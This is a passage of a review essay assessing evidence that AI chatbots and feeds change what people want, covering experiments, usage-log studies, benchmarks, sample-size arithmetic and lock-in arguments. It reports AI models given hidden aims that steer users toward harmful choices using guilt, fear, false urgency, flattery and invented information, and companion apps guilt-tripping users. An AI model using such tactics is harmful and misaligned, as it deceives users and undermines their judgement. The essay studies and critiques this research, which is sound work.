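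The main difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance. A participant might give the manager an 8 because a colleague has just annoyed her, then a 7 two weeks later when she is in a better mood. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift even without any argument.

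The stable control average doesn't rule this out, because it started near the middle. Suppose one control scenario falls from 7.5 to 7 and another rises from 3.5 to 4. Both drift by half a point, but their average stays at 5.5.

The researchers recognised the problem and describe a check in a supplement. They split the control scenarios into those rated above 5 and those rated below, and compared each set with the scenarios in which the chatbot had argued in the corresponding direction. Within the session, ratings changed after persuasion but not in the controls. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency only narrowly reached statistical significance.

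The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks, when ratings of the high-rated control scenarios also fell significantly, though nobody had argued for leniency. The researchers point out that the persuaded ratings held steady over the same period, but if so, the gap between them and the controls narrowed. Showing a lasting effect would require comparing the first rating with the last in both sets, and the check compares only the second with the last. For the stricter direction, the two sets did not differ significantly in how they changed after the session.

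Another problem is that the control conversations were about an unrelated topic. Thinking about the manager's reasons for five minutes might soften a harsh judgement no matter who leads the discussion. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without taking a side.

Even a lasting shift in moral ratings wouldn't show that people's wants had changed. The question about how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved comes a little closer to measuring a want, since it is about what should happen to him. On the researchers' overall measure, the chatbot shifted these answers slightly at first, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. However, the small group that heard arguments for a stricter view favoured harsher punishment at the follow-up.

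### Advice with a hidden aim

None of the studies above gave a chatbot a commercial motive. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close, in an experiment with 233 people. Participants considered imaginary situations in which they had to choose a product or handle an emotional problem. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as choosing a product that did more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant, and rated the options again.

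One assistant aimed to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial situations, people switched in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistants. The figure for the helpful assistant is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent and its results section gives 28.3 per cent, but the difference is large either way.

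The list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions, so a company might get a manipulative assistant by giving it a hidden sales target, without teaching it any psychology. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. Nobody asked them directly whether the assistant had an ulterior motive. In the financial situations, 13 per cent of those with the simpler assistant and 29 per cent of those with the one using tactics mentioned signs of one. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10 per cent did.

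This is good evidence that an assistant with a hidden aim can lead people to worse choices, but it may not show a change in what they want. Participants rated the harmful options higher after the conversation, and Sabour and colleagues call these ratings "preferences". But a shopper who gives a bad product a higher rating may only have come to believe that it is good, while still wanting a reliable product at a fair price. The assistant with tactics sometimes made up information, which changes beliefs directly. Participants also gave their second ratings right after the conversation, about situations they were only imagining. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments for Google DeepMind also leave open whether people's wants changed, since they measured beliefs and behaviour.

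### Persuasion that fades

In one large study of persuasion by chatbots, most of the effect disappeared during the follow-up period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Most of these conversations were with a group of about 4,000 people, who rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a persuader, without knowing whether it was a human or an AI.

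The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared their arguments and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they can produce. Their replies averaged nearly 300 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited their replies to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

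Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. In this group, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining AI effect could still matter in a close vote.

In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Gifts of real money are better evidence than stated intentions. But the AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, and that information can raise a gift without making anyone care more about children, since someone who already cares may give more once she thinks her money will help. If the conversations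 had made people care more, one might expect them to give more of a second bonus about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no such effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

Together with Kirk and colleagues' single-session trial, this makes it doubtful that one conversation often has a large, lasting effect on what a person wants. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, because regular contact might sustain or add to an effect that would otherwise fade.

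### A change the user may welcome

The clearest manipulation and the best evidence that wants changed come from different studies. Sabour and colleagues built assistants to mislead people, but measured choices in imaginary situations. Participants in Shi and colleagues' month-long trial came to favour talking to a chatbot, though nobody had designed the ChatGPT part of the trial to produce that result.

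Some of those participants may be glad of the change. For example, a man who is too ashamed to tell anyone about his divorce might tell ChatGPT because a study prompts him to, find that it helps, and want to do it again. He would know that he was talking to software and would have learned from experience what that is like. The study would have changed his preferences without bypassing his judgement, and knowing more about it would probably not put him off.

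Now suppose the chatbot tells him that it went through a painful divorce too, and he wants its company because he feels it understands. The most relationship-seeking version of Kirk and colleagues' model made claims of this kind. A month with the warm versions also raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Creating a want with a false story is much closer to manipulation, and the want should weaken when he learns that the story is false. If it doesn't, it no longer depends on the belief that produced it. A companion app that made him feel guilty each time he tried to leave, like those De Freitas and colleagues studied, would manipulate him even if it told no lies.

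A fair process can still have a bad outcome. For example, the man with the harmless ChatGPT habit might stop calling his brother, who would have been glad to listen. In the personal-topic group, the share who would choose a human fell by about 10 percentage points, and some of those people may have friends who would notice the change.

A follow-up to either trial could help separate these cases. After the month of conversations, the researchers could withdraw the chatbot for several weeks and explain to a random half of the participants how its design encouraged attachment. They could ask all the participants whether they wanted it back and whether they were glad to want it, and check how often the participants had talked to friends during those weeks. If people who had heard the explanation wanted the chatbot much less than the others did, their attachment had probably depended on not knowing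 how the design encouraged it.

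## How can preference change be measured?

The effect of an AI system on what people want is the change in their wants while they use it, minus the change that would have happened without it. Suppose a music service asks new listeners to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they want to hear jazz. It recommends jazz to a random half of them and leaves it out of everyone else's recommendations. Six months later, the average has risen from 30 to 42 among listeners who got the recommendations and from 30 to 37 among the others:

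effect = (42 − 30) − (37 − 30) = 5

The recommendations caused 5 of the 12 points, and things like friends, fashion and growing older caused the other 7. Nobody can observe the same listener both with and without the recommendations, so the estimate applies to the group, not to any one person.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, write this quantity in a general form:

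τ = (μ_c,p − μ_c,1) − (μ_B,p − μ_B,1)

Here μ is a group's average score, *c* is the group that uses the system, *B* is the comparison group, 1 is the first measurement and *p* is a later one.

### Why the effect is hard to observe

The formula needs a measurement from before people used the system, and for most recommenders and chatbots it is too late to get one. Researchers can instead study new users, or features that reach some countries before others, as ChatGPT's advertisements did. But new users in 2026 differ from the people who joined ten years ago.

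People's wants also change for ordinary reasons. *PRISM-X* (2026) tracked changes in preferences by showing 530 people their own 2023 answers about how an AI model should behave, asking whether the answers still represented their preferences, and inviting them to edit the text. This method can show how much stated preferences drift over the years, but not why, because the study had no similar group that had spent those years without AI. Seeing an old answer may also make people more likely to stand by it.

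Influence can spread to the comparison group. If jazz recommendations raise listeners' ratings of jazz by 5 points, and those listeners' enthusiasm raises their friends' ratings by 2, a comparison between listeners and friends will show an effect of only 3 points.

What people say they want often differs from what they do, and neither alone is a reliable guide to their preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) recommends surveys that track people's considered preferences over time. A convincing study would also record their behaviour.

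### Values before and after a conversation

Rahman and colleagues measured values more directly than most chatbot studies have. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, one at a time. In one, a person has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to them.

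The descriptions came from a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Rahman and colleagues split its 57 items into three sets of 19 so nobody would see the same item twice. They also subtracted each participant's average rating from that participant's scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. The main score was the weight a person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others.

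For the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, but compared with the readers, all three chatbot groups shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

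The typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the result depended on when people were asked. A shift that disappears this quickly isn't a lasting change in what someone wants, although it could still affect a decision made during the conversation. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, which suggests that a company can't detect such shifts by asking users what they think of its product.

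The comparison group also determines what a study measures. In this study, that group read AI-written text, so the estimate covers only the added effect of conversation. It would miss any shift in values caused by reading the text itself.

### What each method can show

No single method provides everything the formula requires.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short experiment with volunteers | Whether a conversation or feed caused an immediate change | Slow change, and whether the effect lasts |
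| Holdout group on a live platform, meaning randomly chosen users who don't get a feature | The feature's effect on real users over months or years | Influence that reaches the holdout group through other people |
| Repeated survey | How stated wants develop over time | What caused the change |
| Usage logs | What huge numbers of people click, ask and write | What they would have wanted otherwise, and what they do elsewhere |
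| Benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts | How often a model uses manipulative tactics | Whether the tactics work on anyone |
| Simulated users | How a model behaves in thousands of conversations | How real people respond |

Using a holdout group comes closest to measuring preference change, but only if the company asks people what they want as well as recording what they click. Most published evidence comes from the other methods.

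### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In research published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- Cards: participants read information cards that favoured one side.
- Hidden aim: participants talked to the model, which had a secret instruction to promote one side, but also an instruction not to deceive them or invent information.
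- Hidden aim plus tactics: the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

Before and after, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their support for a policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented health supplements. They could then act on their view by donating bonus money to a campaign group, investing it in their chosen strategy or paying for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and investments were also invented, but participants didn't know that until afterwards.

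The next table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the promoted side, and how many people committed money. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards. Odds are the share of people who did something divided by the share who didn't. In finance, 65 per cent of people switched when the model used tactics (odds of 1.87), compared with 35 per cent with cards (odds of 0.54). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

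| Outcome | Cards | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

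Chance could explain the differences in donations and in payments for health trials. It could also explain the lower rate of switching in health when the model had only a hidden aim. The model's advantage was clearest in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, the odds of moving at least halfway from their starting point to the extreme were 4.76 times as high with tactics as with cards.

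These figures are hard to translate into amounts of change. A person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having switched, while one who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't. The cards were also persuasive, so the odds ratios measure how much more effective the model was than slanted text, not its total influence.

Most of the outcomes also concern beliefs. The finance task asked people to maximise profit over five years, so a new split between the funds mainly reflects a new belief about returns. The health task comes closer to measuring what people want. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for most users but left three in ten groggy the next morning, while the other took more than an hour and left people clear-headed. Someone who moved towards the faster tablet may now care more about falling asleep quickly, or may just believe that the grogginess is mild. The score doesn't distinguish between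 the two. Akbulut and colleagues also measured it right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether any change lasted.

### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far people change after talking to it (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had a second language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight such tactics. This second model found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden aim.

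How often a model used these tactics (its propensity) did not consistently predict how well it changed minds (its efficacy). In the policy experiments, the model that used them more than three times as often did not do significantly better on any outcome. But in the health experiments, instructions to use the tactics clearly affected how many people switched.

One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The rest of the message may also matter more than the tactics, just as the amount of information seemed to matter more for Hackenburg and colleagues' debating AI.

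The measure of propensity is also uncertain. The checking model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a set of difficult ones. Human judges had trouble too, and ordinary people agreed with the experts no more often than chance would predict. Errors in identifying manipulation may therefore explain part of the gap between propensity and efficacy.

Efficacy has a different problem because it includes honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." Someone who changes her mind about a policy because the model told her a relevant fact counts the same as someone who does so because the model frightened her. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model manipulated anyone, and a model can behave badly and still score low.

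Adding another comparison group could help separate the effect of manipulation from that of open persuasion. Participants in this group would talk to a model that argued for the same side but announced its aim and used only accurate reasons. If the manipulative model changed 49 per cent of participants' minds and the open one changed 45 per cent, manipulation would have added about 4 percentage points.

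Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that test results from one country apply to users in another.

### One and a half million conversations

Usage logs show how people behave when they aren't taking part in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million user conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might distort a user's thinking or conduct. A transcript rarely reveals a user's real values, so they mainly rated the potential for distortion, then searched separately for signs that it had happened.

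| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is following him | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | A user relies on Claude to decide whether her partner is a good person | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | A user lets Claude write a break-up message and sends it unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

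These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

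Value-judgement distortion is the closest of the three to preference manipulation. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual cases, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they looked for signs within the same conversation, such as a user expressing regret. A user who regrets sending a message may come back and complain, and a false belief can conflict with known facts. But someone who has fully adopted a new value has no reason to regret it, so this method would miss the change.

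Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, the share was above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted actions and value judgements. The classifier evidently found some distorted value judgements in this set, though it found none in the main sample.

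The ratings suggest that a company that trains its model on user approval could reward risky conversations, as in Williams and Carroll's simulations. They don't prove that users preferred the risky parts. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### Why single transcripts miss slow change

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation on its own, partly to protect users' privacy. A man who asks Claude for advice every week might say in January that his friends are the most important thing in his life, and by December call them a distraction from work. No single conversation would contain both statements. Each might look like an ordinary request for help with his schedule, and a classifier could reasonably rate all 50 as harmless.

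To notice the change, an analyst would have to link his conversations over the whole year. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversation data for only a limited time, and keeping it longer would create an intimate record of each user's life. A company could avoid some of these problems by following volunteers, although volunteers may differ from other users.

Even linked conversations wouldn't show whether Claude caused the change, because the man might have started a demanding job in June. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether newer models had caused the rise, whether users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or whether different people were giving ratings.

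### Benchmarks and simulated users

A developer can run a benchmark on every version of a model before anyone uses it. DarkBench, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, tests single replies for manipulative patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. Developers can use it to compare models and to check whether an update has made one more manipulative.

But a benchmark measures only how prone a model is to manipulate users. A companion app that tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would get the same score whether real users stayed for another hour or deleted the app. A test of single replies also can't detect influence that builds up gradually.

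Simulated users allow longer tests, and researchers can expose them to manipulation that would be unethical to try on people, but they may not behave like people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with language models, the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative tactics more than doubled, from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when Gemini was instructed to use them and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it was given only a hidden aim. As with human participants, the share was higher when Gemini was instructed to use the tactics.

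Simulated users are even less reliable evidence of preference change, because their wants change only in ways the simulation allows, as with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated readers. A language model playing a user has no explicit rule for how its wants change, but it has no lasting wants either. It can write that it now prefers the chatbot to its friends, but this is not evidence of what a person would come to want.

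### Measuring persistence and spread

In *When LLMs Manipulate* (October 2026), Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues propose ways to measure how long an effect lasts and whether it spreads to other people, which most tests leave out. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI advice, some of it neutral and some appealing to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. They measured participants again after a day and after a week.

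The persistence index runs from 0 to 1. After a week, it was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral advice. If the index measured only the lasting effect of manipulation, neutral advice would score close to zero, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. Even the gap is hard to interpret, because every participant received every kind of advice, and if someone trusts AI more a week later, it isn't clear which kind was responsible.

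To study how effects spread between people, Asif and colleagues showed participants excerpts from other participants' answers. They trained a model to predict people's behaviour and used the weight it gave to each connection between participants as a measure of influence. But a connection can help with prediction even if neither person influenced the other, for example if both had received the same sort of advice. The researchers also arranged who read whose answers, so the result doesn't show how far an effect would spread among friends.

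The exact figures are unreliable because some of the reported statistics conflict. The paper gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and people's vulnerability to it as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It also reports that the type of advice explained 41 per cent of the relevant variation in vulnerability, but its own test result implies about 19 per cent. The paper measures compliance, trust and emotional reactions, but not what people want.

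To measure whether a change in preferences lasts, researchers could give each person only one kind of advice and question them again months later. To test whether it spreads to other people, they could randomly assign whole schools or towns so that nobody gets a new feature in some and half the people get it in others. If people without the feature changed more in places where others had it, the influence had probably spread.

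### How many people would a study need?

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between two percentages:

n = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two percentages and *d* is the difference between them, both written as decimals. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. With this value, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*, and a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists.

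In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the share of people who would choose a chatbot to talk about personal issues rose by 6.5 points, from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. To detect a difference of that size between users and non-users, a study would need 16 × 0.287 × 0.713 / 0.065², or about 775 people per group. To detect a difference of 1 point from a base near 25 per cent, it would need about 30,000 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

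| Difference to detect, from a base near 25% | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 6.5 points | about 800 |
| 2.5 points | about 5,000 |
| 1 point | about 30,000 |

These sample sizes count only people who finish the study. If three in five drop out, a study that needs 30,000 people per group has to recruit 75,000 per group. Measuring everyone's preferences at the start lets researchers adjust for those earlier answers. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people required.

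The rule also helps interpret results that look like failures. Each condition in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments had about 1,200 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in the share who donated. The observed difference was about 2.5 points, so the model may have had no effect on donations, or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

A change of just 1 percentage point among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would amount to 12 million people. Few academic studies are large enough to detect a change that small, and even the six-month study of alternative feeds had fewer than 10,000 participants. A holdout group of 30,000 would be tiny for a large platform, at 0.0025 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

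Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment in which changes to the feeds of 689,003 users shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The experiment didn't measure what those users wanted. Companies that run large tests already have the users and software to measure this. They could add a few questions about what people want, then repeat them months later. Outside researchers can rarely do the same unless the company cooperates or a law requires it to.

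## Should it rank beside labour displacement and misalignment?

AI-driven preference manipulation does not yet rank beside labour displacement or misalignment in documented harm. Payroll records show young workers falling behind in jobs exposed to AI, and investigators have traced a real cyberattack to AI agents acting outside their assigned tasks. There is no comparable evidence that AI has changed what a population wants. The case for ranking it higher depends on how bad it could become, how hard it would be to notice, and how little work has gone into looking for it.

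### What "major" could mean

A risk can be major in three ways. Its expected harm, which is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability, can be high. Its worst case can be terrible, even if unlikely. Or more work on it could achieve a lot, usually because few people have worked on it so far.

These meanings can produce different rankings. Suppose, for example, that another £1 million of research would remove 0.1 per cent of the expected harm from a common problem, 0.2 per cent from a rare catastrophe and 1 per cent from a neglected problem.

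| Invented risk | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Harm avoided by another £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, moderate harm | 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Rare catastrophe | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Neglected, milder harm | 50% | 60 | 30 | 0.30 |

The common problem has the highest expected harm, the catastrophe has the worst outcome, and the neglected problem offers the best return on new research. A finance minister, a researcher who studies human extinction and a charity with a small budget could therefore rank them differently even if they agree on all the facts.

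Preference manipulation is also hard to rank because its harm has no agreed unit. Economists can count lost wages, but anyone measuring the harm of a changed preference must first decide whether to judge the change by the person's old preferences or their new ones. Any estimate of expected harm would therefore include a moral judgement.

### Small effects on very large numbers of people

The usual argument for calling the risk major starts with scale. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 76,000 a day, or about 28 million a year. A company that checked 1,000 conversations before release would expect to find fewer than one, so an ordinary test can miss an effect that occurs very often in wide use.

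The figure of 76,000 conversations a day does not show how many people are affected, since one user in a crisis might account for dozens of them. It also doesn't show how many of those people would have formed the same false belief without the chatbot, or how long the belief lasts. The underlying rate measures the potential to distort beliefs, so it doesn't show how many people come to want something new. Multiplying a rate by so many conversations makes benefits look large too. If 1 per cent of the same conversations helped someone, that would be a million a day.

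A second argument is that small changes could accumulate if people became worse at noticing and correcting them. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of unaffected people acquire a craving they would rather not have, and 20 per cent of those with such a craving get rid of it. If *a* is the yearly rate of acquiring the craving and *r* the yearly rate of recovery, the share of people who have it eventually settles at:

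share = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

With these numbers, the share is about 9 per cent. It would rise to 17 per cent if AI became twice as good at creating the craving, and to 29 per cent if AI stayed equally persuasive but people's judgement weakened so that only 5 per cent recovered each year. A modest influence could therefore become a large problem if it also damaged the judgement people use to resist it.

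The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review produced with the help of more than 100 experts, describes early findings that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. But failing to check a chatbot's answer is different from failing to notice a change in one's own wants, so the recovery rate in this example remains a guess.

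### When culture no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed someone to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power.

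Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. A good recipe spreads because it is useful, while a cult may spread by exploiting loneliness. Both need human hosts, which limits the damage they can do, because a custom that destroys the community practising it tends to disappear too. If AI systems could create culture, select it and pass it on to each other, an idea could keep spreading even while it ruined the people who held it.

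Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as an early example. Sydney was an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now fall into a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The example is also only a partial fit, because people who found Sydney fascinating did most of the spreading.

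Another part of the argument is that AI could invent and test new kinds of influence faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies learn to handle new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, but slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues call this shared knowledge cultural "antibodies". AI can also offer unlimited patience and affection, which many people can't easily get elsewhere, so they have a good reason to let it into their lives before they understand the risks.

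Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether a culture shaped by AI would still be good for people. They accept that culture has always changed what people want, and they do not object to AI merely for doing the same. They point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They also describe a milder future in which human art flourishes but has little influence beside culture made by machines, and they don't consider that future obviously bad in itself.

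This argument describes a mechanism whose conditions most of today's products don't yet meet. Feeds and companion apps still need people to watch, click and pay. An app that ruins its customers' lives will eventually lose many of them, although gambling businesses show that a company can survive for a long time on customers it harms. The more extreme outcome requires AI systems that produce and consume culture largely among themselves.

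*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A society losing control of its economy and government might also struggle to keep building chips and power stations, which would slow the process down.

### Could a population get stuck?

Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this loop could cause lock-in, where one set of ideas or values becomes so dominant and persistent that alternatives fade away.

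In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own imperfect measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines what everyone believes. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their excessive confidence. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group is certain never to settle on the truth when:

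(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

When λ₂ is 1, people trust the AI's stated confidence as much as their own. With 100 people and a trust level of 0.1 in each direction, the left side equals 1, so a little more trust is enough to cause lock-in.

Under this formula, lock-in is not inevitable even with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and an AI that learned from the average of its users would do the same. If its trust in each person were 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users would cancel out and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

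The theorem also applies only to beliefs. The unknown number has a true value, so the group can be wrong about it. A taste for jazz can't be true or false, so a population can't converge on a false taste. Its tastes could still become less varied, and Qiu and colleagues looked for this in two further tests.

The first was a simulation in which 100 language-model agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another language model that summarised their own opinions back to them. On every topic, the agents converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work among language models told how far to trust the authority, but people may be more stubborn.

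The second test used a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on another website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in messages about morality, politics or religion, and checked whether that variety changed when the site switched to a newer model version. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which they had data. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active individuals, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

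Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests for them. The messages also don't show what people want, because someone can stop asking a chatbot about religion and still care about it just as much.

### Reasons for doubt

Many people warned that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections, but Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that its effects were much smaller than predicted. They found that traditional sources of influence, such as politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered more. Although AI makes misleading content cheaper to produce, they also argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool and that new messages struggle to reach people who already have too much to read and watch.

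These points apply to what people want as well as how they vote. Family, friends, work and money influence what people want over decades, and a chatbot's influence competes with all of these. The experiments on feeds found small effects on attitudes, and most of the persuasive effect of a single chatbot conversation disappeared within months.

But an election tests whether strangers can change people's votes by pushing messages at them. An assistant or companion doesn't have to compete for attention in this way, because users come to it, often daily and with personal problems. The difficulty of reaching an audience is therefore a weaker objection to worries about chatbots than to worries about fake videos. Competing influences aren't fully separate from AI either, since a feed's algorithm helps determine which friends and politicians a person hears from. Both month-long chatbot trials also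 found changes in whether people wanted AI company, though neither followed participants long enough to show whether the changes lasted.

People also adapt. Most internet users have learned to ignore spam, and they may learn to discount a chatbot's flattery. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI could change faster than people learn. That is possible, but flattery is an old trick, and people may easily recognise it in a new product after one bad experience. Longer trials could measure whether a tactic loses its effect on people who have met it before.

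Another objection is that governments might overreach if they took the risk seriously. An official who can declare that someone's desire for a chatbot companion isn't really her own could say the same about her religion or her political party. Well-intentioned governments can also do harm by overreacting. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* warns that policies driven by fear can limit free expression. It cites Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences, whereas the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

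A regulator can avoid much of this danger by judging what the system does rather than what users want. For example, it can ban companion apps from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye without deciding whether people should want such apps. Anyone who claims that a whole population has come to want the wrong things does have to make that kind of judgment. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the remedies, but it has little bearing on how likely or severe the problem is.

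### What has happened to jobs

Evidence about labour displacement is better, but it doesn't show mass unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. It did find that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

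The 19 per cent figure compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. For example, if both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group rose to 105, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed group at about 85. Some of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer people rather than dismissing anyone. The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

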